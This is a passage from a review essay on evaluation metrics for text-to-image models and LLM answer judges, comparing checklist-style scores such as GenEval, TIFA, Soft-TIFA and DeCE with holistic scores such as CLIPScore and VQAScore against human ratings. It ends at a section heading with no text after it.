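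GenEval passes a picture only if it meets every requirement. For "a photo of a red dog and a green bench", it checks that there is a dog, that there is a bench, that the dog is red, and that the bench is green. If the bench is brown, the picture scores 0, whereas averaging the four checks, as TIFA does, would give it 0.75. GenEval's published code records whether each picture passed and the reason for any failure. The final score is the average of the pass rates for the six types of prompt.

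So GenEval checks separate criteria but doesn't average the results. The argument that errors cancel across many checks doesn't apply to its score for a single picture, because one wrong verdict can turn a pass into a fail. Errors may still cancel across the 2,212 pictures in a full run, but the same would be true of a judge that gave each picture one overall pass or fail.

GenEval requires an image to pass every check, so detector mistakes should make it stricter than people, and the results fit this. Images from the generator IF-XL scored 0.61 with GenEval and 0.72 with human annotators, and those from Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.50 and 0.57. The comparison is rough because the annotators saw images for only 100 of the 553 prompts.

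The separate checks help identify a generator's specific errors, which an overall score cannot do. IF-XL passed 97% of the one-object prompts but only 13% of the position prompts, and it tended to put the first object mentioned on the left, whatever the prompt said. Stable Diffusion 2.1 often swapped the colours of two objects.

### GenEval's agreement with human annotators

The human study in *GenEval* used 1,200 pictures: 400 from each of the two generators and 400 that a search tool retrieved from a web collection. For each picture, five crowdworkers recorded the number, colour and position of the objects and rated how well the picture fitted the prompt, giving 6,000 annotations in total.

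In 83% of cases, GenEval agreed with the annotators on whether a picture was correct. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other in 88% of cases. CLIPScore reached 80% under favorable conditions. It needs a cut-off to pass or fail a picture, and the study used the cut-off that worked best for each type of prompt. The study also tried four versions of CLIP and used the best overall for its main comparison.

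| Percentage agreement with annotators | GenEval | CLIPScore, best CLIP version overall | CLIPScore, original CLIP version | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 95.3 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Two objects | 79.9 | 82.8 | 72.0 | 87.2 |
| Count | 82.3 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 90.1 |
| Colour | 80.8 | 82.7 | 81.1 | 85.4 |
| Position | 82.3 | 68.2 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| Two objects with colours | 79.9 | 73.2 | 72.3 | 85.3 |
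| Overall | 83.4 | 79.8 | 77.3 | 87.8 |

GenEval does better than the best overall version of CLIPScore on prompts that involve counting, position or matching colours to objects, and slightly worse on the other three types. The 22-point lead on counting reported in the paper is over the original version of CLIP. The lead is nine points over the version used as the paper's main comparison. Choosing the best of the four versions for each type of prompt would raise CLIPScore's average to about 82%, less than two points behind GenEval. That would favour CLIPScore, because the same annotations would be used to choose the versions and to test them.

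GenEval also involved some tuning. Raising its confidence threshold for counting from 0.3 to 0.9 increased Cohen's kappa from 0.37 to 0.65. The study cross-validated this choice, and agreement on the held-out annotations was still about 82%.

Tuning a cut-off for each type of prompt also hides a drawback of CLIPScore. As Cho and colleagues point out, a score of 0.3 is low for a realistic picture but high for pixel art, so a fixed cut-off wouldn't work for mixed styles. This matters less when ranking pictures made from the same prompt in the same style.

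### Neither paper measured repeatability

Neither study scored the same images repeatedly to see whether the scores changed, and there was little reason to. Hu and colleagues describe evaluation with the TIFA benchmark as "a deterministic process" because the questions are fixed and the VQA model always picks its most probable answer. They worried that OpenAI might change GPT-3 without notice, which would affect people using it to write questions for new prompts, so they released their own question-writing model. GenEval's detector and rules are also fixed. Like CLIPScore, both methods are therefore free of the random scoring error that repeated judging would reveal.

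*GenEval* reports that its overall scores vary by 0.01 to 0.02 across random seeds. This variation comes from generating new pictures, so it shows how much a generator's results vary and gives almost no information about the judge. Given Stable Diffusion 2.1's results on each type of prompt, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.008 if the pictures were independent.

TIFA's human data comes closest to evidence of stability. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.67 for ratings from 1 to 5 and 0.88 for answers to individual questions. The same twenty students gave both the ratings and the answers. But the ratings required judging a whole picture, while the questions could be as easy as "Is this a dog?" A fairer test would add up each student's answers for a picture and measure how well the totals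 agree. The overall ratings were also partly counts, so the data is even harder to treat as a comparison between counting and holistic judgement.

Both papers did test validity, and their results support Ikezogwo and colleagues' other claim, that counts correlate well with human judgement, at least for faithfulness to a prompt. But the results don't show that counting was the reason, because TIFA also uses a much more capable and slower model than CLIP. TIFA took 1.6 seconds per picture with mPLUG, while Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 pictures a minute on different hardware. Separating the effect of counting from the effect of the model would require the same VQA model to answer the questions and give the same pictures an overall rating. Neither paper did this, though a later metric, VQAScore, comes closer by asking a VQA model a single question about the whole prompt.

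## Do counted image metrics beat newer single-score judges, and do they last?

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) introduced VQAScore, a stronger alternative to TIFA than CLIPScore was. Like TIFA, VQAScore relies on a VQA model, but it needs only one question per picture.

### One question about the whole prompt

For the prompt "the moon is over the cow", the question is: Does this figure show "The moon is over the cow"? Please answer yes or no. The VQA model doesn't have to commit itself to an answer. It computes a probability for every possible next word, and the score is the probability of "Yes":

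$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{image, question})$$

This is a holistic score, since one judgement covers the whole prompt, but its scale is much finer than a rating from 1 to 10.

Lin and colleagues compared TIFA, Davidsonian Scene Graph and VQAScore on TIFA's 160 prompts and 800 pictures, using human ratings that Cho and colleagues collected later. They ran each method with the same three VQA models, so a better VQA model can't explain the differences between methods. Two of the models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, already existed, and Lin and colleagues trained the third, CLIP-FlanT5. Pairwise accuracy is the percentage of picture pairs on which a metric and the human raters agree about which picture is better or that the two are tied. Pearson correlations are multiplied by 100 here.

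| VQA model | Measure | TIFA | Davidsonian Scene Graph | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Pairwise accuracy | 60.0 | 61.8 | 70.1 |
| InstructBLIP | Pearson | 56.5 | 63.4 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Pairwise accuracy | 60.4 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Pearson | 49.3 | 55.6 | 58.9 |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | Pairwise accuracy | 60.4 | 61.4 | 71.2 |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | Pearson | 46.3 | 49.0 | 66.2 |

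VQAScore beats the better of the two counted metrics by six to ten points on pairwise accuracy. On correlation, the scene graph metric leads by five points with InstructBLIP, but VQAScore leads with the other two models. Pairwise accuracy probably favours metrics with finer scales, because a counted metric gives the same score to many pictures that people rank differently.

The gap was small on three other test sets with fairly ordinary prompts. Lin and colleagues measured AUROC, the percentage chance that a metric scores a random matching picture above a random mismatched one. With LLaVA-1.5 as the judge, VQAScore beat the scene graph by two to three points.

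The gap was much wider on Winoground, a test of captions whose meaning depends on how the words fit together. Each item has two pictures and two captions, such as "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily" and the same sentence with the moods swapped. A metric passes an item only if it matches each picture to its caption and each caption to its picture. With CLIP-FlanT5, VQAScore passed 46.0% of items, TIFA 16.0% and the scene graph 9.8%. Random scoring would pass 16.7%, and people pass 85.5%.

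For the happy caller, the scene graph's questions included "Is the someone happy?", "Is there another person?" and "Is there a phone?" The answer to all three is "yes" for both pictures. The pictures differ in which person is happy, and these questions don't test that. The judge, LLaVA-1.5, added to the problem by answering "yes" to 80% of the scene graph's questions whose right answer was "no".

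But decomposing the prompt accounts for only part of the gap. Lin and colleagues also scored the scene graph's questions by the probability of "yes", and scored the single question by the model's plain answer. These are the percentages of Winoground items that CLIP-FlanT5 passed:

| | Plain yes-or-no answer | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | 9.8 | 28.3 |
| One question | 15.3 | 46.0 |

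Using probabilities instead of plain answers added 18.5 points with separate questions and 30.7 with a single question. Using a single question instead of separate ones added 5.5 points with plain answers and 17.7 with probabilities. Probabilities therefore account for more of the gap between 9.8 and 46.0 than keeping the prompt whole does. If a model answers "yes" for both captions, plain answers produce a tie, which counts as a failure, while probabilities may still favour the right caption.

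### Two audits from 2024

Human ratings are a debatable standard for this kind of comparison because it is unclear how to rank different errors, such as missing fruit and a shirt of the wrong colour. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with T2IScoreScore, a test that compares a picture only with others that have the same errors plus more. For a prompt about a boy in a green shirt posing with fruit, the test might include correct pictures, pictures with a blue shirt, pictures without fruit, and pictures with both mistakes. The test has 165 prompts and about 2,800 pictures. A metric's ordering score is the average rank correlation between its scores and the number of errors, with 100 for a perfect order.

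CLIPScore scored 71.4. Depending on the VQA model, TIFA scored between 71.0 and 77.9 and the scene graph between 70.4 and 79.6, excluding Fuyu, a model that did badly with both. GPT-4V gave the best results but used roughly a million times as much computation as CLIPScore. On the subset where generators made mistakes without being given prompts written to produce them, CLIPScore's 69.3 beat ten of the fourteen combinations of counted metric and VQA model.

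Ties complicate this result too. If four pictures have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, the scores 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 get a perfect correlation, while 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 get only 0.95. Saxon and colleagues point out that this handicaps CLIPScore, which almost never gives two pictures the same score. Their other main measure has the opposite bias. It measures how far apart the scores of two neighbouring groups of pictures are, regardless of which group scores higher. CLIPScore got 90.7 on it, and no counted metric got more than 85.0. But the groups average only about three pictures. With three in each, random scores on a fine scale would get 57 on average, while a count that gave all six pictures the same total would get zero. CLIPScore's lead on this measure is therefore weak evidence.

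The choice of judge model mattered more than the style of question. Excluding Fuyu, switching from TIFA's questions to the scene graph's changed the ordering score by less than three points for every VQA model, while switching models changed it by up to nine.

Saxon and colleagues did not test VQAScore, but they did test VIEScore, in which a model writes out a rating from 0 to 10. With LLaVA-1.5 as the judge, VIEScore got an ordering score of 37.8, whereas the same model answering TIFA's questions got 74.5. The comparison isn't exact, because VIEScore also takes picture quality into account, but the gap is very large. A counted score may therefore do much better than one kind of holistic score, a rating that a model writes out, and still do worse than another, a probability from the same kind of model.

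*What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024) examined what counted metrics respond to by comparing CLIPScore with three of them: TIFA, the scene graph and VPEval. In VPEval, a language model writes a small program that calls on a detector, a text reader and a VQA model. The counted metrics' scores correlated moderately to strongly with one another, but mostly only weakly with CLIPScore. So when all three counted metrics agree about a picture, that is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent metrics would be.

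Ross and colleagues also found that the expected answer was nearly always "yes" or the first option on the list, which are the answers VQA models tend to give anyway. A program that always printed "yes" or the first option would get a high score without using the image. When they replaced the VQA model with a language model that had no access to the image, scores fell only slightly.

This is a problem for reading a score of 80% as "80% of the prompt is in the picture", but it does less damage to rankings. A model that can't see the picture gives the same answers for every picture made from a prompt, so its scores can't separate one generator from another, and the metrics in the study did separate generators. Scores also dropped sharply when Ross and colleagues paired prompts with random pictures, so the VQA models' answers did depend on the images.

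Two of their other arguments seem weaker. They report that metric scores barely correlate with "visual properties", but they measured those properties from the words of the prompt, for example by how easily a word calls up a mental image. They also found that scores on everyday captions fell steeply as the number of questions rose, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.97, and suggested that the VQA step might be unnecessary. But every picture made from the same prompt has the same number of questions, so that number can't show which picture is better.

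Both audits used VQA models such as LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2, which are much weaker than current ones, so their figures are weak evidence of how a counted metric would perform with a 2026 judge. But the metrics are designed to expect the answer "yes", and a better judge doesn't change that.

### How GenEval drifted

GenEval has a different weakness, since its detector and rules have stayed the same while generators have changed. To study this benchmark drift, Kamath and colleagues ran all 553 GenEval prompts through eight generators and had three people judge whether each picture matched its prompt. They collected 23,226 judgements, including those for a second set of pictures made from rewritten prompts. The gap in the table is the human score minus GenEval's, calculated before rounding.

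| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

The gaps are large enough to change the ranking. Bagel scores 3.4 points above Gemini on GenEval but 5.4 points below it when people judge the images. Developers of new generators often claim progress based on gains of two or three points.

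Drift also made GenEval seem to leave plenty of room for improvement when some generators had nearly reached its maximum score. Many recent generators work better if a language model first adds detail to the prompt. When prompts were expanded this way, people judged 94.8% to 96.7% of pictures from Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini to be correct, but their GenEval scores were only 79.6 to 87.2.

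One cause is the detector's training data, COCO, a collection of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the detector correctly identifies a table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labels one drawn by Bagel a bench, so Bagel's picture fails. Other faults have existed since 2023. The rules may fail a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two bounding boxes overlap too much. If an object has holes, the background shows through and can spoil the colour check.

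However, the gap would have grown even if GenEval's accuracy had never changed. Suppose people judge a share $h$ of a generator's pictures correct, and the evaluator wrongly fails a share $a$ of those and wrongly passes a share $b$ of the rest. Its score is then

$$h(1-a) + (1-h)\,b$$

When about half the pictures are correct, wrongly passing bad pictures and wrongly failing correct ones roughly cancel out. When nearly all are correct, there are hardly any bad pictures to pass by mistake, so the wrongly failed pictures pull the score down. With $a$ = 13% and $b$ = 14% for every generator, the formula comes within two points of GenEval's actual score for six of the eight generators. The exceptions are Flux.1-dev, with a predicted score of 67.4 and an actual score of 62.9, and Gemini, with a predicted score of 82.0 and an actual score of 75.4.

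So about 11 of Gemini's 17.7 points could be due to Gemini being a better generator, and only about 7 to the evaluator making more mistakes on its pictures. This estimate comes from fitting two error rates to eight data points, so it isn't proof, but both rates are plausible for an evaluator that disagreed with people on 17% of pictures when it was new. If this account is right, any judge that sometimes fails good pictures will drift in this way as generators improve, whether it counts criteria or gives one score. But constant error rates can't reverse a ranking, so the reversal of Bagel and Gemini suggests that the detector is less accurate on some newer pictures.

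### Soft-TIFA

GenEval 2, the replacement that Kamath and colleagues propose, has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven: two numbers, two objects, a colour, a material and a position. The templates that produce the prompts also produce one question for each element, so no language model can leave anything out. A VQA model then answers the questions, and a method called Soft-TIFA averages the probabilities $p_i$ that it assigns to the $N$ correct answers. There are two versions:

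$$\text{arithmetic} = \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_N}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{geometric} = (p_1 \times \dots \times p_N)^{1/N}$$

If the model gives six elements of the bicycle picture a probability of 0.95 and the number of cows 0.05, the arithmetic mean is 0.82 and the geometric mean is 0.62. TIFA's plain count would be 6/7, or 0.86. A single failure lowers the geometric mean more, and Kamath and colleagues use it to estimate whether the image gets the whole prompt right.

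All the methods used Qwen3-VL, a model from September 2025, as the judge, and were compared with human judgement. Geometric Soft-TIFA had an AUROC of 94.5, the arithmetic version 93.0, VQAScore 92.4 and TIFA 91.6. Soft-TIFA, a counted metric, had overtaken VQAScore by adopting VQAScore's use of probabilities.

The test suited it, however, because the annotators ticked off a picture's elements one by one and counted the picture as correct only if every element was ticked, a rule the geometric mean approximates. When Kamath and colleagues left the prompts in their original form, the arithmetic version got 92.8, slightly less than VQAScore's 93.5. The prompts also divide neatly into separate facts, unlike the Winoground captions.

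A high AUROC means that the metric ranks good pictures above bad ones, but its scores may still be too high or too low overall. Gemini's geometric Soft-TIFA score was 44.6, while annotators found only 31.0% of its pictures fully correct. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the figures were 5.2 and 2.5%. The 13.6-point error for Gemini is not much smaller than the 17.7-point error that discredited GenEval, though it is in the other direction. The arithmetic version did much better, coming within two points of the human score for single elements for all six newer generators.

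Kamath and colleagues also argue that metrics built from small questions stay reliable for longer. They tested this on eight image generators, using three VQA models from the same family, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. VQAScore agreed well with human judgments on generators older than the VQA model and less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with human judgments declined less.

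They suggest that unfamiliar pictures confuse a VQA model less when each question is about one small thing, but they didn't test this separately. They predict that Soft-TIFA will hold up, though they admit it may show the same decline over a longer period. The model they recommend, Qwen3-VL, is newer than all eight generators, so their data can't show how well it will judge pictures from later ones. Newer VQA models are also generally more capable, which makes it hard to tell whether an old one fails because the pictures look unfamiliar or because the remaining errors are harder to spot.

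Scores on GenEval 2 have risen quickly. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) raised one generator's geometric Soft-TIFA score from 34.16 to 71.46 without training it. The system turns the prompt into a fixed list of checks, applies them to each picture with detectors and other visual tools, and uses the failures to decide whether to edit the picture or start again. Generating 32 pictures and keeping the one with the best overall score reached only 41.60. Even if the list is no more accurate than an overall score, it helps by identifying what to fix. If the only failed check is the number of cups, the system can add a cup. But EPIC's checks closely resemble the questions behind the benchmark's score, and geometric Soft-TIFA had already scored Gemini too high, so 71.46 doesn't mean that 71% of the pictures are right.

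### The same judge with different questions

*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested every method with the same recent judge, Qwen3.5-27B, so its results can show how much the questions contribute. The figures are Spearman correlations with three sets of human ratings. Soft-TIFA here is the arithmetic version, with questions written by the judge model.

| | GenAI-Bench | TIFA's 160 prompts | RichHF-18K |
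|---|---|---|---|
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

Whether Soft-TIFA or VQAScore does better depends on the prompts. Soft-TIFA is slightly ahead on TIFA's test set, and VQAScore is far ahead on GenAI-Bench, which Lin and colleagues created. Each method therefore leads on the test set from its own line of research. This could reflect bias, but the kinds of prompts may also explain it. GenAI-Bench includes many prompts like "there are more people standing than sitting", which are hard to split into facts that can be checked separately.

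The judge model matters about as much as the method. In tests by Ramos and colleagues, switching from the smaller, older Qwen3-VL-4B to the better model raised Soft-TIFA's correlations by 0.10 to 0.13 and VQAScore's by 0.05 to 0.08. VQAScore's lead on RichHF-18K shrank from 0.08 to 0.02. Counting gained more than the single question did, although part of its gain may come from better questions, because the same model writes them. This is another reason not to rely on the comparisons from 2024.

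A better judge didn't fix the errors that come from always counting "yes" as the correct answer. If the prompt is "a bookshelf with no books" and the question is "Are there books on the shelf?", the right answer is "no", so a correct picture is marked down. On a test of captions with negations, Soft-TIFA was right 19.1% of the time with Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 84.7% for VQAScore.

DEPICT, the metric that Ramos and colleagues propose, has the model answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the caption alone. If $p^v$ and $p^t$ are the probabilities of "yes" from the picture and from the text, and $\bar{p}^v$ and $\bar{p}^t$ those of "no", the score for the question is

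$$a = p^v p^t + \bar{p}^v \bar{p}^t$$

For an empty bookshelf, the probability of "no" might be 0.95 from the picture and 0.9 from the caption. The score is then 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86, while Soft-TIFA would give 0.05. Each question has the weight $|p^t - \bar{p}^t|$, so a question that the caption doesn't clearly answer counts very little. This rule alone raised accuracy on negations from 19.1% to 88.3%.

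The final DEPICT score is the plain average of this weighted count and VQAScore's single probability. It has the highest correlation in all three columns of the table, but it leads the better of the two older approaches by only 0.022 on GenAI-Bench, 0.018 on TIFA's prompts and 0.011 on RichHF-18K. Only the GenAI-Bench lead has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. On Winoground, where relations between the parts matter most, DEPICT passed 74.5% of items, compared with 75.5% for VQAScore alone and 64.8% for Soft-TIFA.

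## Do human and machine raters agree more when they check criteria?

The tests of image metrics use human ratings as the standard. But how much people agree may depend on whether they grade a whole picture or check it piece by piece, as models can also do. In Hu and colleagues' study, students agreed more on single questions about a picture than on overall ratings of it, but some of the questions were very easy. A larger study asked people about the same pictures in four ways.

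### Four ways to rate a picture

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected about 108,000 human judgements of pictures from four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Muse and a version of Imagen. Annotators used four rating forms:

- **Five-point scale.** One grade for how well the picture matches the whole prompt.
- **Word marks.** A verdict on each word of the prompt.
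- **Yes-or-no questions.** The kind of questions that Davidsonian Scene Graph produces, with people answering them.
- **Side by side.** A choice between two generators' pictures for the same prompt.

About 1,000 prompts came from existing collections. A language model, with some help from people, produced another 1,000 to test particular skills, such as counting or putting text in a picture. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the three forms that rate one picture at a time.

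| Generator | Collected prompts: scale | Word marks | Yes-or-no | Skill prompts: scale | Word marks | Yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Muse | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| SDXL | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

On the skill prompts, annotators agreed more when they used either detailed form than when they used the scale, for every generator. On the collected prompts, word marks had the highest agreement, averaging 0.76. Yes-or-no questions averaged 0.66 and the scale 0.64, but the questions led only because of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the other three generators, the scale averaged 0.73 and the questions 0.66. Side-by-side choices had the lowest agreement, averaging 0.45 on collected prompts and 0.49 on skill prompts.

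The type of prompt may explain why yes-or-no questions helped in one set but not the other. Wiles and colleagues noticed that annotators disagreed about prompts that need special knowledge, such as one about a bottle of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink), and about subjective ones, such as "a futuristic sculpture". Splitting the sculpture prompt into yes-or-no questions still leaves "Is the sculpture futuristic?", which is no easier to judge than the original prompt.

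As with the students' answers to TIFA's questions, the alphas aren't quite comparable, because those for the detailed forms apparently measure agreement about a single word or question. If every picture clearly shows the dog and clearly lacks the lettering the prompt asked for, annotators will agree perfectly on both questions, but all the pictures will get the same total. High agreement on questions therefore doesn't guarantee that the totals separate good pictures from bad ones.

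### Did the form change which generator won?

On all three forms for rating one picture at a time, SDXL had the highest average on the collected prompts and Muse had the highest on the skill prompts. Lower positions changed between forms. On the collected prompts, with ratings converted to a range from 0 to 1, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was only 0.01 behind SDXL on both the scale and the word marks, but it came last on the yes-or-no questions, with 0.76 to SDXL's 0.86.

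Wiles and colleagues also tested whether the differences between generators were statistically significant. By this stricter standard, SDXL and Muse were about equally good on the collected prompts. Muse was the best generator overall, losing only two of its twelve comparisons on collected prompts (against three rivals on each of four forms) and none on skill prompts.

The four forms conflicted less often when Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts on which annotators largely agreed. On the 725 remaining skill prompts, all four gave the same results. On the 531 remaining collected prompts, the yes-or-no questions still often gave different results from the other forms. For individual pairs of pictures, each of the other three forms predicted the side-by-side choice only about 70% of the time.

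Annotators can also answer correctly and still produce a misleading score if the questions are wrong. For a prompt that asked for a scene with no cars, three of the generators got perfect scores on the scale and the word marks but only 0.5 on the yes-or-no questions. The list included a question about whether there were cars, so the correct answer, "no", lowered the score. The problem with negation that Ramos and colleagues found in counted metrics therefore affects scores based on human answers too.

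Whether a counted metric beats a holistic one can even depend on the form of rating. On the collected prompts, TIFA had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the five-point ratings, compared with 0.27 for PyramidCLIP, a CLIP variant that gives one score. But PyramidCLIP matched 64.3% of people's side-by-side choices and TIFA only 41.7%, perhaps because TIFA gives both images the same total in so many pairs.

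Wiles and colleagues' metric, which averages a VQA model's confidence in the right answers, had only a slightly larger advantage over VQAScore when human raters had also counted criteria. With the same judge model, its correlation with human ratings was 0.07 higher than VQAScore's when raters gave yes-or-no answers on skill prompts. For the other five combinations of rating form and prompt set, its lead was between 0.01 and 0.04.

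### Should the judge split the answer or the reference?

A language model that compares an answer with a reference text can take the points it checks from either the answer or the reference. Zhang (2026), *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, shows why this choice matters with a question about when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. According to the reference, construction of the bridge started on 28 July 1923 and construction of the arch began on 26 October 1928. The answer gives only the first date.

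A judge that splits the answer into claims finds one, which the reference supports, so the answer passes its only check. A judge that splits the reference into facts finds two, and the answer covers one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled this answer "supported" with the first method and "partially supported" with the second.

The second method has the opposite weakness. If the answer gave both dates and added that the bridge opened in 1950, which the reference doesn't support, it would still cover both facts, but only two of its three claims would pass.

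Checking the answer's claims measures *precision*, the share of its content that is right, while checking for the reference's facts measures *recall*, the share of the required content that it includes. TIFA and GenEval measure recall because they take their checks from the prompt, so they can detect a missing dog but not an unwanted elephant. HealthBench also has criteria for unwanted content, but only the kinds its physicians thought to list.

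Zhang compared four designs for judging an answer in a single model call. One splits the answer into claims, one splits the reference and one splits both. The fourth uses a holistic rubric that lists correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style, with an instruction not to split the answer into claims. Within each comparison, the designs used the same judge model and inputs, and their instructions were about equally detailed.

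The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two answers per question. One answer was a copy of the reference, so the right label was "supported". The other answer varied by dataset. ASQA has questions with several possible meanings, and QAMPARI has questions with several right answers. For both, the other answer covered about half of the reference set, so the right label was "partially supported". For TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the other answer was false, so the right label was "unsupported". The table gives the percentage of correct labels for two of the datasets.

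| Dataset | Judge | Splits the answer | Holistic rubric | Splits the reference | Splits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |

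On ASQA, splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the holistic rubric and used 28–29% more tokens. Splitting the answer was 7.3 to 15.5 points less accurate than the rubric and also used more tokens. Gemini's 55.0% accuracy when splitting the answer is very poor, since a judge that labelled everything "supported" would get 50%. Gemini recognised 12.5% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer, 45.5% with the holistic rubric and 74.5% when it split the reference.

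On QAMPARI, the holistic rubric was already more than 99% accurate, so splitting the reference barely helped and used 63–69% more tokens. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, splitting the answer worked slightly better than the rubric for every judge. The difference was statistically significant only for Gemini and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Zhang tested on two of the designs.

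The comparison is uneven because the holistic rubric mentions completeness and the main prompt for splitting the answer doesn't. When Zhang added completeness to the splitting prompt on a sample of 50 ASQA answers, Opus 4.6's accuracy stayed at 78%, compared with 88–94% for three versions of the holistic prompt.

A more important limit on what the experiment shows about counting is that the judge chooses the label itself, with no formula to combine the checks. This is implicit aggregation. The requested format also puts the label before the list of claims, so if a model follows that order and writes nothing beforehand, the list can't affect the label. Much of the difference may therefore come from what the instructions make the judge look for, and little from ticking off items.

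This could also explain why splitting both texts did worse on ASQA than splitting only the reference. If a fixed rule had made any answer with a missing fact "partially supported", a second list could not have made the judge more lenient.

### What counts as a complete answer?

Under the strict rule used to label ASQA, an answer is incomplete if it leaves out anything in the reference. Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and disagreed with the rule on nine of the 20 from ASQA. For example, Zhang accepted as correct an answer that gave the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but not the date of its passage.

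These hand-made labels reversed the order of the designs. Splitting the answer matched 54 or 55 of the 60 labels, depending on the judge; the holistic rubric matched 52 or 53; and splitting the reference matched 50 to 52. The differences are tiny, and the labels come from one person who may have known what the judges had decided, so the results don't show which design most people would agree with. However, the reversal does show that the large gains on ASQA depend on expecting an answer to include every fact in the reference.

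That standard can be too strict for ordinary answers. Zhang had two Claude models each answer 50 ASQA questions and assumed that all 100 answers were complete. The judges that split the reference accepted 19–36% of them, compared with 30–74% for the holistic rubric. Some of the answers were probably incomplete, so we don't know how many of the rejections were mistakes.

### DeCE and the lawyers' requirements

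In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) propose DeCE, a method that splits both texts and keeps the two results separate. They tested it on 224 legal questions. Attorneys wrote a reference answer to each question and divided it into required information and merely helpful information, such as additional case law.

DeCE first extracts the claims in the AI's answer and checks each one against the whole model answer. The share that passes is the precision, $P$. It then turns the required information into a list of criteria and checks whether the AI's answer meets them. The share that it meets is the recall, $R$. Yu and colleagues combine the two in a standard formula that gives more weight to recall:

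$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

If the model answer supports half of an AI's claims and the AI meets four of five requirements, then $P = 0.5$, $R = 0.8$ and $F_2 = 0.71$. Swapping the values of $P$ and $R$ would lower $F_2$ to 0.54.

DeCE's scores correlated at 0.78 with those of legal experts, compared with 0.35 for an overall grade from 0 to 4. Both methods used the same judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same model answer. G-Eval and GPTScore, which grade precision and recall without listing individual claims, reached 0.42 and 0.48.

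RAGChecker also splits both texts into small claims, but it treats all the claims as equally important. It reached only 0.38, hardly more than the overall grade, so splitting the text wasn't enough to produce close agreement with the experts. DeCE probably did better largely because the attorneys had already marked what a good answer must contain.

But the human standard also favours DeCE. The experts scored each answer separately for precision and recall, and Yu and colleagues combined the scores with the formula DeCE uses. Judging recall meant deciding whether an answer met the criteria, so the experts may well have used the same list as DeCE. They also gave overall grades, but only to GPT-4o's answers. The standard covers 100 answers to 20 questions. Only one expert scored each answer, so we can't tell how closely two experts would have agreed.

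The list of requirements itself seems sound. Experts reviewed all 979 criteria, changed 12% of them, discarded 0.7% and added 2%.

Precision is harder to interpret because a valid precedent cited by an AI counts as unsupported if the reference answer omits it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median precision of about 0.42 therefore doesn't mean that 58% of its claims were false. The overall judge rated 71.3% of its answers excellent.

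Separate scores still help identify what a model does badly. Gemini had nearly perfect recall but lower precision than a smaller model that Yu and colleagues had trained on legal texts. The overall grade hid this difference. *Thomson* (2026) also reports that the separate scores revealed weaknesses shared by all the models, such as multi-step legal reasoning.

### Does a checklist always help?

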